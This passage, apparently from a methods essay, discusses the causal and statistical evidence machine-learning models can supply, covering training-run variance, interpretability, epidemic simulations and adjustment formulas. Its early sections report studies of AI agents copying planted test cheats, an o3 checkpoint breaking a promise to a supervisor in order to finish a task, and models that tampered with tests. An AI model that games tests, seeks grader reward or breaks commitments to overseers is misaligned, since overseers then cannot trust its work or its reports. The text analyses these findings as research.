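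The experiments don't establish the claim for AI agents in general. The first 14 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A typical condition had 84 agents, but they worked on only 14 problems, with six agents on each. For a claim about other problems, the number of problems matters more than the number of agents.

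Extending the result to deployed agents is harder still. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments can't show how often a cheat would arise in ordinary work. Every task also had a test that no program could pass without cheating. Agents may have much less reason to copy a cheat when they can succeed without one.

### Counting training runs

Vaid's agents all used models whose training was finished. When the claim is about a training method, each training run supplies only one example.

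Suppose a laboratory trains five models with each of two training recipes, using different seeds, and scores all ten on the same test. The recipes average 71.2 and 70.1, and the scores within each have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the difference is 1.0 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.63. With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from roughly −0.4 to 2.6. The first recipe may well be better, but the data are also compatible with its being slightly worse.

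Suppose the test has 10,000 questions and the scores are percentages of correct answers. Someone could pool the answers, treat each recipe as having 50,000 independent trials, and get an interval of about 0.5 to 1.7, which looks like a clear difference between the recipes. But the trials aren't independent, because all 10,000 answers from one model are affected by the same chance variation in its training run. A longer test would measure each of the ten models more precisely, but it wouldn't reduce the variation between runs. More runs would narrow the interval calculated from the models' scores. With eight runs per recipe and the same averages and spread, that interval would just exclude zero.

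Using the same seed for both recipes reveals both potential outcomes for that seed, but the recipe's effect may differ for other seeds, so the comparison still requires several runs.

Variation of this kind has caused problems in practice. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Henderson and colleagues, who found that random seeds helped make standard results in deep reinforcement learning hard to reproduce. The paper also collects cases in which a published advantage disappeared on re-examination. For example, one review found that machine learning predicted clinical outcomes no better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

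Herrmann and colleagues mainly argue that most experiments in machine learning are exploratory, although researchers present them as confirmatory. In a confirmatory experiment, the researcher fixes the hypothesis and the analysis before testing. Exploratory work looks for hypotheses worth testing, and the researcher can reasonably change direction along the way. Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods. The inventors know their own method best, and they may choose datasets that suit it. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of survival prediction in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could rank almost anywhere, depending on the datasets, the performance measure and how the results were combined.

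They add that nobody has defined the population from which benchmark datasets come, so it isn't clear what a win on twelve of them implies about a thirteenth. Their position paper doesn't estimate how much published work would fail to replicate, but their argument doesn't depend on that number. If a laboratory tried twenty new recipes and compared only the best with the old one, the interval calculated above would be too favorable to the new one, and a reader couldn't tell from the two averages. Vaid's study is closer to the confirmatory ideal because Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis of each experiment before running it.

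### Reward-seeking across one training run

Training a leading model is so expensive that there is often only one run to study. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They wanted to know whether the model was coming to aim for what the grader rewarded rather than what the developers intended. A model with either aim behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so watching the model isn't enough to tell which aim it has.

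They therefore intervened on what the model had learned about the grader. They took checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different stages of training) and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents had to contrast the two authorities because, in earlier trials with documents about only one, models inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing.

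In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

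The comparison between the two late copies supports a causal claim about that checkpoint. Both copies started from the same model, and the content of the documents changed the rate at which they broke the promise by 78 percentage points. However, the researchers tested retrained copies and drew a conclusion about the original, which assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They checked the method on models they had trained to favour a known authority, and it mostly identified the right one, but they didn't compare the copies with the originals across a broad range of other tasks.

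The claim that training increased reward-seeking depends on comparing the early checkpoint with the late one. This is better than a before-and-after comparison of a person, because a stored checkpoint doesn't age, so any difference between the two must come from the training in between. But that training also made the model more capable and its reasoning longer, and either change might explain the result. Højmark and colleagues examined such explanations and found none adequate. Their best evidence comes from separate tests of four checkpoints on harmless choices of coding style. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely absorbed documents better, those choices should also have changed more.

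All of these results come from one run. Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts, but like the extra test questions, those attempts measure the checkpoint, not the variation between runs. Two other models, which Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in ways that led them to tamper with the tests, provide some support. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The shift grew in both models but by very different amounts, so the o3 figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in another model.

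The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises, so the percentages don't apply to a deployed product. Generalizing to deployment is even harder when a model treats a task as a test, because it may behave differently when nothing suggests one. For example, gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

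### Whether an intervention singles out a mechanism

Researchers can also intervene inside a trained network. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace one component's output with the output it gave on another prompt, and record how the answer changes. This measures a real causal effect, but it doesn't establish that the component is *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Even if changing the activity in one layer makes the model refuse under the tested conditions, it doesn't follow that this layer holds the refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against a new way of tricking the model.

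One network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could examine every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates.

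They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions had not ruled out either one.

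Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Matching a network to an algorithm requires a map, a rule for translating the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, then under a few assumptions any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task. They also trained complicated maps on untrained language models with random parameters. The task was to work out from a sentence which of two people was receiving something, and the match under intervention was 100%. An untrained model can't do this task, so the match presumably came from the map.

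Defenders of these methods have good replies. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and the proof doesn't apply to those. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues followed through training, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, as one would hope. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

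A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That seems right for someone who only wants to control the model in situations like those already tested. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use the explanation in other situations, because two explanations can fit the results of every intervention so far and still predict different results for the next one.

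Researchers could at least state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its causal claim would follow from its evidence. They report the same result for another 30 papers, but the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details of those, which would be unlikely to show such a section.

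Sampling also affects findings about a network's internals. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers seldom report the uncertainty in the circuits they find. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the circuit can change with a new batch of similar prompts or with rewording. They attribute the effect of rewording to the model, which tends to use different circuits for differently worded prompts. In that case, a circuit found with one wording describes how the model handles that wording and may not apply to others.

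Some of these assumptions can be tested directly. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one component at a time can miss interactions, in which one component's effect depends on what another is doing. They tested for an interaction in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the same task of working out who receives something, for which other researchers had already traced a circuit. They changed an earlier component of that circuit and measured whether a later one still had the same effect on the answer. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the separate measurements were a good guide to that link. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, partly because a comparison with control components remained unresolved.

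## What a trained model represents, compared with a hand-built simulation

To learn about epidemics or patients from a program, a researcher needs parts of the program to correspond to things in the world. The makers of a hand-built simulation decide what each part stands for as they write it. Nobody does this for a trained model, and philosophers disagree about what its internal parts represent, or whether they represent anything.

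### Parts that stand for parts

Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, use the SIR model of epidemics as their example of traditional modelling. It divides a population of *N* people into *S* who can still catch the disease, *I* who have it and can pass it on, and *R* who have recovered or died. In its usual form the model has three equations:

- d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*
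- d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*
- d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die.

Every symbol has a counterpart in the epidemic. Halving β shows what would happen if people halved their contacts, because β represents the rate of infectious contact. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the number of infectious people rises until only a third of the population is still susceptible, since d*I*/d*t* is positive as long as *S*/*N* exceeds γ/β. With β = 0.15, it stops rising when two thirds are still susceptible. Both results follow from the equations, so running the simulation would not reveal that β*SI*/*N* was the wrong formula, for instance because people mix mostly within their households.

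Very large simulations can have the same kind of structure. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke describe how physicists at the ATLAS detector simulate a proton collision. They simulate the hardest impact between two constituents of the protons, then the shower of particles it sets off, the composite particles that form from the shower, and the decay of the unstable ones. Separate software simulates how the surviving particles interact with the detector. Some of these pieces come from theory and others only summarise measurements, so the correspondence is looser in some places than others.

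### The dispute over agent-based models

Epidemiologists have argued about how much a simulation of individual people can establish. In an agent-based model, researchers write rules for how each person behaves, meets others and falls ill, and the computer applies the rules step by step. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* (2012) explains that these models are attractive because a researcher can run one as a control, change one rule or starting condition, and run it again on the same simulated population, which gives her both potential outcomes.

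In 2015 Brandon Marshall and Sandro Galea argued for using these models to estimate causal effects, especially where one person's exposure affects another person's outcome, as with infections. Miguel Hernán commented that this would give theory more weight, relative to data, than epidemiologists were used to. Diez Roux argued in *The Virtual Epidemiologist* that a causal conclusion from such a model is valid only to the extent that the model represents the real dynamics, so modelling "will never replace causal inference based on empirical observation".

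Even a model with the right causal structure can give wrong results if some of its inputs come from another population. *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference* (Murray, Robins and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with simulated patients. The parametric g-formula is a kind of simulation. The researcher uses one population's records to estimate how patients' health and risk of death depend on their history, then simulates that population over time with the treatment set to a chosen value. Agent-based modellers do something mathematically similar, but they often take their inputs from several populations.

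*Causal Inference Using Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula* (Murray, Robins and colleagues, 2015), an earlier summary of the work, describes three cohorts of 100,000 people with HIV and a treatment that had no effect on mortality. The cohorts differed only in how common an unknown risk factor was, and this factor affected both mortality and a confounder that changed over time. The g-formula estimated mortality correctly in every cohort, and so did the agent-based model when all its inputs came from the cohort being modelled. When any input came from elsewhere, the agent-based model estimated mortality incorrectly and often estimated a treatment effect that did not exist.

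A made-up example shows how a treatment can appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that, with or without treatment, half of frail patients and a tenth of other patients die within a year. Nobody records frailty, but doctors record blood counts. These are low in all untreated patients and in frail treated patients, and normal in the other treated patients. In the first population, 20% of patients are frail. A modeller there finds death rates of 50% for treated patients with low counts, 10% for treated patients with normal counts, and 18% for untreated patients.

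The modeller now applies these rates to a second population, where half the patients are frail and so half the treated patients have low counts. The model gives a death rate of 30% with treatment (half of 50% plus half of 10%) and 18% without it. The treatment appears to cause deaths, although the true rate is 30% with or without it. Both populations have the same causes and effects. The error comes from combining one population's death rates with the other's blood counts.

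The g-formula avoided the bias because it used each cohort's own data. Modellers usually borrow numbers because they have no such data for the population they care about, so it would be unfair to call the g-formula simply the better method. Marshall later worked with one of the critics on a compromise. *Emulating Target Trials to Improve Causal Inference From Agent-Based Models* (Murray, Marshall and Buchanan, 2021) proposes that modellers first describe the randomised trial they would like to run and then design the model around it. This makes them state what effect they are estimating and what they must assume to carry it over to another population.

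Finding suitable inputs is still hard. *Incorporating social determinants of health into agent-based models of HIV transmission* (2025) points out that the inputs should be causal effects, but that many studies of, for example, housing and HIV risk record both at a single moment. Losing a home can lead to losing a job, and having no job makes it harder to find a home, so the direction of cause is difficult to establish. *Understanding social context in HIV and drug use via community-informed computational modeling* (2025) varies which places simulated people visit, and so whom they meet as partners, while holding condom use and the number of partnerships fixed. The researchers are careful to describe the results as causal evidence "assuming the validity" of the simulator. They say that explaining real HIV rates would require comparing the model with those rates and with rival explanations.

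### Models that represent only as a whole

Freiesleben and colleagues call a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the phenomenon. The SIR model is like this, and so is a simple statistical model they fit to the Portuguese pupils' grades. It predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as

10.46 + 0.77*x*,

where *x* is the pupil's grade in Portuguese minus the average, 12.55. The 10.46 is the expected mathematics grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese, and each further point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 in mathematics. A 95% confidence interval for the second number runs from 0.63 to 0.91. If the assumptions behind the model are right, one can read these facts about pupils directly off the formula.

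They then trained a three-layer neural network on all the pupils' recorded attributes, including age and parents' education. The mean squared error on pupils not used in training fell from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that improvement presumably came from the extra information, since the simple formula had only one input. But the network's weights can't be read the same way. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

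Some researchers hope to find meaning in a network's individual parts, and they have found units in image networks that respond to recognisable things. Freiesleben and colleagues are doubtful, because one well-known unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and changing such units often doesn't affect the prediction as a change in the supposed concept should. They propose treating the network as representing the phenomenon only as a whole, through how its outputs vary with its inputs. They see the difference from other models as one of degree, because complicated statistical models, and even some physical theories, also have parts that are hard to interpret.

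Termine and colleagues trace the difference to how people build the models. Writing the SIR equations required some knowledge of infection. Someone training a network chooses an architecture to suit the type of data, such as images or text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Neither step requires knowledge of the subject, so Termine and colleagues call the process "theory-indifferent". They compare the result to what philosophers call a phenomenological model, a formula fitted to measurements without assuming any structure behind them.

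Many philosophers disagree, arguing that theory enters whenever scientists decide what to measure or which problem to solve. Termine and colleagues accept that using a model in science requires theory, and that a model can pick up theory from its data. The remaining dispute is partly about where building a model begins. For the New Zealand risk equations, leaving out earlier high blood pressure probably mattered more than anything in the fitting.

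### The best possible predictor

If a model represents something only as a whole, we need to know what that is. To find out, Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a perfect model would output, given how training scores errors.

Suppose the training penalises the square of each error, as it did for the grades. Take all the people who share the same inputs *x*, and let the model predict some number *c* for them. The expected penalty is

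E[(*Y* − *c*)² | *X* = *x*] = Var(*Y* | *X* = *x*) + (E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] − *c*)².

The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among these people, which no prediction can change. The second is zero only if *c* equals their average outcome, so the best possible predictor is the conditional mean, *m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]. A large error doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, because the inputs may leave much of the outcome undetermined.

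The best prediction for the same records depends on how errors are penalized. If 8 out of 100 women with the same inputs develop heart disease, and *Y* is 1 for those who do and 0 for the rest, the best prediction under squared error is the mean, 0.08. Under absolute error it is the median, 0, so a perfect model would return 0 for all 100 women.

A conditional mean can also yield a causal effect, but only if the data meet certain conditions, and a low squared error does not establish that they do.

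### From a question to an answer in five steps

A real network only approximates the best predictor, and the researcher's question is often narrower than the one the network answers. Freiesleben and colleagues set out a procedure for getting from one to the other, using the grades as their example:

1. State the question in terms of probability. Here it is how the expected mathematics grade depends on the Portuguese grade, or E[*Y* | *X*ₚ], where *X*ₚ is the Portuguese grade.
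2. Check that the best predictor could answer it. A perfect network would return *m*(*X*), the expected mathematics grade given all the attributes. Averaging this over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer, because E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]. The researcher therefore needs to know how the other attributes vary among those pupils.
3. Turn that calculation into a procedure that also works on an imperfect network. It has to be continuous, so that a network close to the best predictor gives an answer close to the right one.
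4. Estimate the answer from the available data. Freiesleben and colleagues added six copies of the records, with the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by one, two or three points to reflect inconsistent marking and pupils' good and bad days. They then averaged the network's predictions at each grade.
5. Work out the uncertainty, both from having a limited set of pupils to average over and from having an imperfect network.

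The last step produced the wide bands below 8 and above 17, where there were few pupils. Even those bands may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the training method would be right on average over many datasets, which nobody can test. Reusing the same data to imitate new samples can also understate the variation.

Averaging the pupils' actual mathematics grades could have answered this question without the network. The procedure is more useful when the inputs are cheap to collect and the outcome is expensive to measure or hasn't happened yet, because the model can then predict the missing outcomes.

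The second step also explains why auditing a model and using it to learn about the world require different experiments. An auditor wants to know how the program behaves, so she can try combinations of inputs that no pupil has. Someone studying pupils can't use those outputs, because they describe no real pupil. By this standard, we can learn something about women in New Zealand from the change from 8% to 11% only if women with the same characteristics exist both on and off the medication. Even then, the change is an association, like the one between the grades, which doesn't show whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve a pupil's mathematics.

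### Opacity, evidence and causal language

Freiesleben and colleagues treat the obscure interior of a network as something to work around, while Boge and Grünke ask why it is obscure. In their view, a particle-physics simulation is hard to understand because it is so complex, and a deep network because of the method that produced it. Physicists can make progress on the simulation by studying how its component models relate to one another. With a network, researchers have to study the learning process, and may still be unsure what the network has learned.

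The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to learning about the world from a machine-learning model is uncertainty about how the model connects to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. As Freiesleben and colleagues summarise the argument, nothing prevents people from gaining such knowledge if they can assess this "link uncertainty". The New Zealand equations support Sullivan's view, since anyone can inspect them and they are still a poor guide to what the pills do. Opacity can make a weak link harder to notice, but making the model transparent would not strengthen the link.

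Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, objects to causal language even when the claim is only about the model. Buijsman argues that a machine-learning system is an abstract mathematical object. Electrical processes in a computer cause it to print "11%", but the same model could run on another computer, and a hardware fault could change what the machine prints without changing the model. In Buijsman's view, explanations of the model should therefore be mathematical, describing how its output depends on its input or how the function it computes depends on the training data. For example, developers of face-recognition systems reduced the gap in accuracy between lighter and darker skin by making the training data more representative.

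On this view, the three-point difference between 8% and 11% is a difference between two values of a function, and calling it a causal effect is a mistake. This matters little to the person running the program. Buijsman agrees that running it is often the easiest way to find out how the output depends on the input, and everyone expects the same numbers from a computer that works properly. One can also treat the running program as the object of the experiment, as in the reply to Beisbart. But Buijsman's description has a practical advantage, since people may be less tempted to apply the conclusion to patients if they think of it as a fact about a function.

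### Good orbits, bad gravity

A model may predict something accurately without capturing how it works. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very well from the fact that they move in ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a trained model would discover Newton's laws. They used those laws to generate orbits for ten million imaginary solar systems, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

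Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further, on a small number of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had organised its predictions around Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. In a larger test, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

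That comparison somewhat favors the model that received the masses directly. The transformer received only positions, and a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass. The transformer may therefore have failed partly because the orbits contain very little information about the planet's mass.

The same paper's experiments with the board game Othello don't have this problem, because the list of moves determines the board. Models trained on such lists chose a legal next move about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues trained one model further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model seems to have kept enough information about the board to predict moves and lost much of the rest.

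Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure with gravity to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model no information about which bins were neighbours. The model therefore had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and it did so badly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler, one-planet set-up and varied how many past positions the model could see.

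When the model had access to only two positions, it resembled Newton's, in that a linear formula could recover the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, it looked more like Kepler's. The fit for the force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the ellipse could be recovered almost perfectly.

This shows that a transformer can represent forces, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. The force in this set-up depends only on the planet's current position, which every version of the model receives, so the test measures how conveniently the network encodes the force. It doesn't establish that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

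The choice of two positions also came from physics. In Newton's mechanics, the current position and the one before it are enough to determine the next over a short interval. Liu and colleagues used this knowledge to get a model with recognisable forces inside, though Termine and colleagues may be right that people can build an accurate model without it. If Liu and colleagues had considered only accuracy, they would have chosen the other model, because the versions that saw more past positions predicted the orbits better.

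## How the training data decide whether a change of input measures a causal effect

A model can predict as well as possible and still give the wrong effect for a treatment, even on whether it helps or harms. Suppose a hospital has a model that returns exactly the death rate among patients with the given inputs, which is the best possible predictor under squared error. Whether switching the treatment input shows the treatment's effect depends on how doctors chose whom to treat and on what the records include.

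### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Half of this hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The treatment lowers the risk of death from 0.50 to 0.40 in severe patients and from 0.10 to 0.05 in mild patients. Ignoring chance variation, the records of 1,000 patients look like this:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
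|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 165 | 500 | 90 |

The effect is −0.10 for half the patients and −0.05 for the other half, so the average effect is −0.075.

Without severity as an input, the model can learn only from the bottom row. It predicts a risk of 165/500 = 0.33 for treated patients and 90/500 = 0.18 for untreated ones, so switching the input from "no" to "yes" raises the predicted risk by 0.15. Both predictions are correct. A treated patient picked at random has a 33% chance of dying, because 80% of treated patients are severely ill. Records of a million patients would only make the estimates of these two risks more precise.

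Suppose the model also receives severity. It returns the four risks 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10. Switching the treatment input for each of the 1,000 patients while leaving severity unchanged, then averaging the changes, gives −0.075, the true effect.

The result depends on which patients she averages over. If she averages the predictions for treated patients over only those whom doctors treated, she gets 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.18, so the difference is again the misleading 0.15. Freiesleben and colleagues averaged this way for the Portuguese pupils' grades, which is why their result is only an association.

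The hospital could also leave severity out of the model and change how it assigns the treatment. If a coin toss decides who is treated, half of each group is severely ill. The death rate is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225 with treatment and 0.30 without it. In a model trained on these records, switching the treatment input from untreated to treated changes the predicted death rate by −0.075. The same algorithm, inputs and procedure gave +0.15 before.

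### Different hospitals with the same records

No algorithm, however clever, can find the treatment's effect from the original records without using severity. Imagine another hospital where all patients are equally ill, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, and the treatment raises the risk of death from 0.18 to 0.33. Its records, like the first hospital's, show 165 deaths among 500 treated patients and 90 among 500 untreated ones. An algorithm given only treatment and death receives identical data from the two hospitals, so it produces the same model for both.

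Recording severity isn't enough to determine the treatment's effect unless somebody knows how the severity arose. Suppose that in another hospital everyone arrives mildly ill and a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Of those who get it, 80% become severely ill, compared with 20% of the others. Patients then die at the rates in the table. Every number in the table is unchanged, and averaging over severity still gives −0.075. But here the treatment raises the risk of death by 0.15, because it makes more people severely ill. The date of the severity assessment would reveal the difference, but the table doesn't include it.

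These hospitals illustrate the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved about Pearl's three levels. They describe a system with a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a function that determines each variable from its causes and from unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. An intervention replaces one function with a constant. For every such model, another model generates exactly the same observational data but gives a different result for some intervention.

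The theorem also covers the step from interventions to counterfactuals. In some special systems, experiments settle every counterfactual question, but these systems have measure zero, meaning that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one of them.

Finding no association doesn't show that there is no effect, either. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The treatment may do nothing, but the same data would arise if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment and didn't receive it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

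Researchers therefore have to add causal knowledge to the data, or as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright put it, "no causes in, no causes out". In the original hospital, they have to know that severity came before treatment and that nothing else influenced both treatment and death.

### The adjustment formula

Averaging over severity is a case of a general formula. If *T* is the treatment, *Y* the outcome and *X* the other inputs, then under the right conditions

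E[*Y* | do(*T* = *t*)] = Σₓ E[*Y* | *T* = *t*, *X* = *x*] P(*X* = *x*).

The first factor in the sum is what a perfect model returns. The second is the share of the whole population with each value of *X*. Replacing this second factor with P(*X* = *x* | *T* = *t*), the share among people who had that treatment, turns the formula into the plain association.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that machine-learning practitioners already compute the right-hand side of the adjustment formula, often with no causal purpose, whenever they draw a partial dependence plot. This popular plot shows how a model uses an input. To make one, they set the input to the same value for every person in a dataset, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. With a perfect model, the height of the curve is exactly what the formula gives.

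The curve shows a causal effect if the other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two conditions:

- None of the other inputs is an effect of the treatment, directly or through other variables.
- Together they block every back-door path, meaning every route between treatment and outcome in the causal graph that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment.

In the original hospital, the only back-door path is treatment ← severity → death, and including severity blocks it.

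Adding every available variable to the model may fail to meet the second condition. Suppose a hospital admits people if they are very ill or live far away. Even if distance and illness are unrelated in the town, admitted patients who live nearby are more likely to be very ill than those who live far away. If doctors also consider distance when they choose a treatment, comparing patients with the same admission status can create an association between treatment and death. Zhao and Hastie give a graph in which adjusting for one variable blocks one back-door path but opens another in this way, so the researcher has to adjust for something else as well.

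Zhao and Hastie also try the method on real data, using three kinds of model to predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston from air pollution, crime, the number of rooms and other attributes. To read the plots causally, they assume that pollution doesn't affect the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path, and they say that these assumptions are their subjective judgement. The plots suggest that pollution made little difference to prices until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped. They leave open whether the drop was caused by pollution or by some unrecorded difference between the areas.

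Occasionally a researcher can estimate a causal effect without measuring the confounder. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes the front-door criterion, which applies when the whole effect of a treatment passes through a measured intermediate step. If no confounder distorts the link from the treatment to that step or the link from the step to the outcome, she can estimate the two links and combine them. Few real problems seem to meet these conditions, and researchers rarely use the method.

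### Inputs on the causal path

Even with randomised data, changing the treatment input can give the wrong answer about the treatment's effect if another input is itself an effect of the treatment. Suppose a hospital assigns a treatment by coin toss and records a week later whether each patient has recovered from the initial infection. The treatment raises the share who have recovered from 0.4 to 0.8. Of the patients who have recovered, 10% then die of complications, compared with 50% of the others, whether or not they had the treatment.

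The risk of death is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 with the treatment and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34 without it, so the effect is −0.16. But a perfect model with both treatment and recovery as inputs returns 0.1 for anyone who has recovered and 0.5 for anyone who hasn't, so switching its treatment input doesn't change its output.

Zero is the correct answer to a different question, namely how much the treatment would change the risk if it could not change recovery. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that partial dependence plots show direct effects of this kind on the model's output. In their example, parents' income *P* raises school funding *F*, and both affect graduates' starting salary *S*. Apart from noise,

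*F* = 2*P*³ and *S* = *F* − *P*².

If *P* rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, the salary falls by 0.75. If funding changes according to the first equation, the change in funding adds 1.75 to the salary, which then rises by 1 overall. An accurate partial dependence plot would slope downwards, even though raising parents' income would raise salaries.

Loftus and colleagues propose supplying a separate causal model of the inputs, so that when the researcher changes one input, the others change as they would in the world. The researcher must then defend that model too, and it can't correct a predictor that has learned the wrong relationship. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on data from the example, its predicted salary rose with family income at fixed school funding, whereas the true salary falls. Presumably the training data included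 few rich families with poorly funded schools, because income and funding rise together.

### Patients the records do not contain

The problem is worse when some combinations of inputs never occur. Suppose the original hospital starts treating every severe patient and still treats 20% of the mild ones. Its records now contain no untreated severe patients, so a model's estimate of their risk has to be extrapolated from other patients, and two models that fit the records perfectly can give very different estimates.

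One model might estimate from the mild patients that treatment changes risk by −0.05 and apply the same change to the severe ones. Another might be a decision tree that first separates treated patients from untreated ones and then splits only the treated by severity, so every untreated patient gets a predicted risk of 0.10. For a severe patient, switching the treatment input to "yes" raises the tree's prediction from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaged over everyone, the tree's effect is +0.125, while the true effect is still −0.075. Severity is an input to both models, and there is no hidden confounder. Testing the models on more records from the same hospital wouldn't show which one is wrong, because those records would also lack untreated severe patients.

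A medical model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 seems to combine this problem with an effect on the causal path. It learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The reason was a policy of sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman calls the extra care a confounder, but it looks more like a step on the path from asthma to survival. The low predicted risk may have been correct under that policy, but it would have been a dangerous reason to send patients with asthma home. Adding intensive care as an input might not have helped. If doctors always followed the policy, the records contained no patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

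### Whether success shows that an algorithm has found causes

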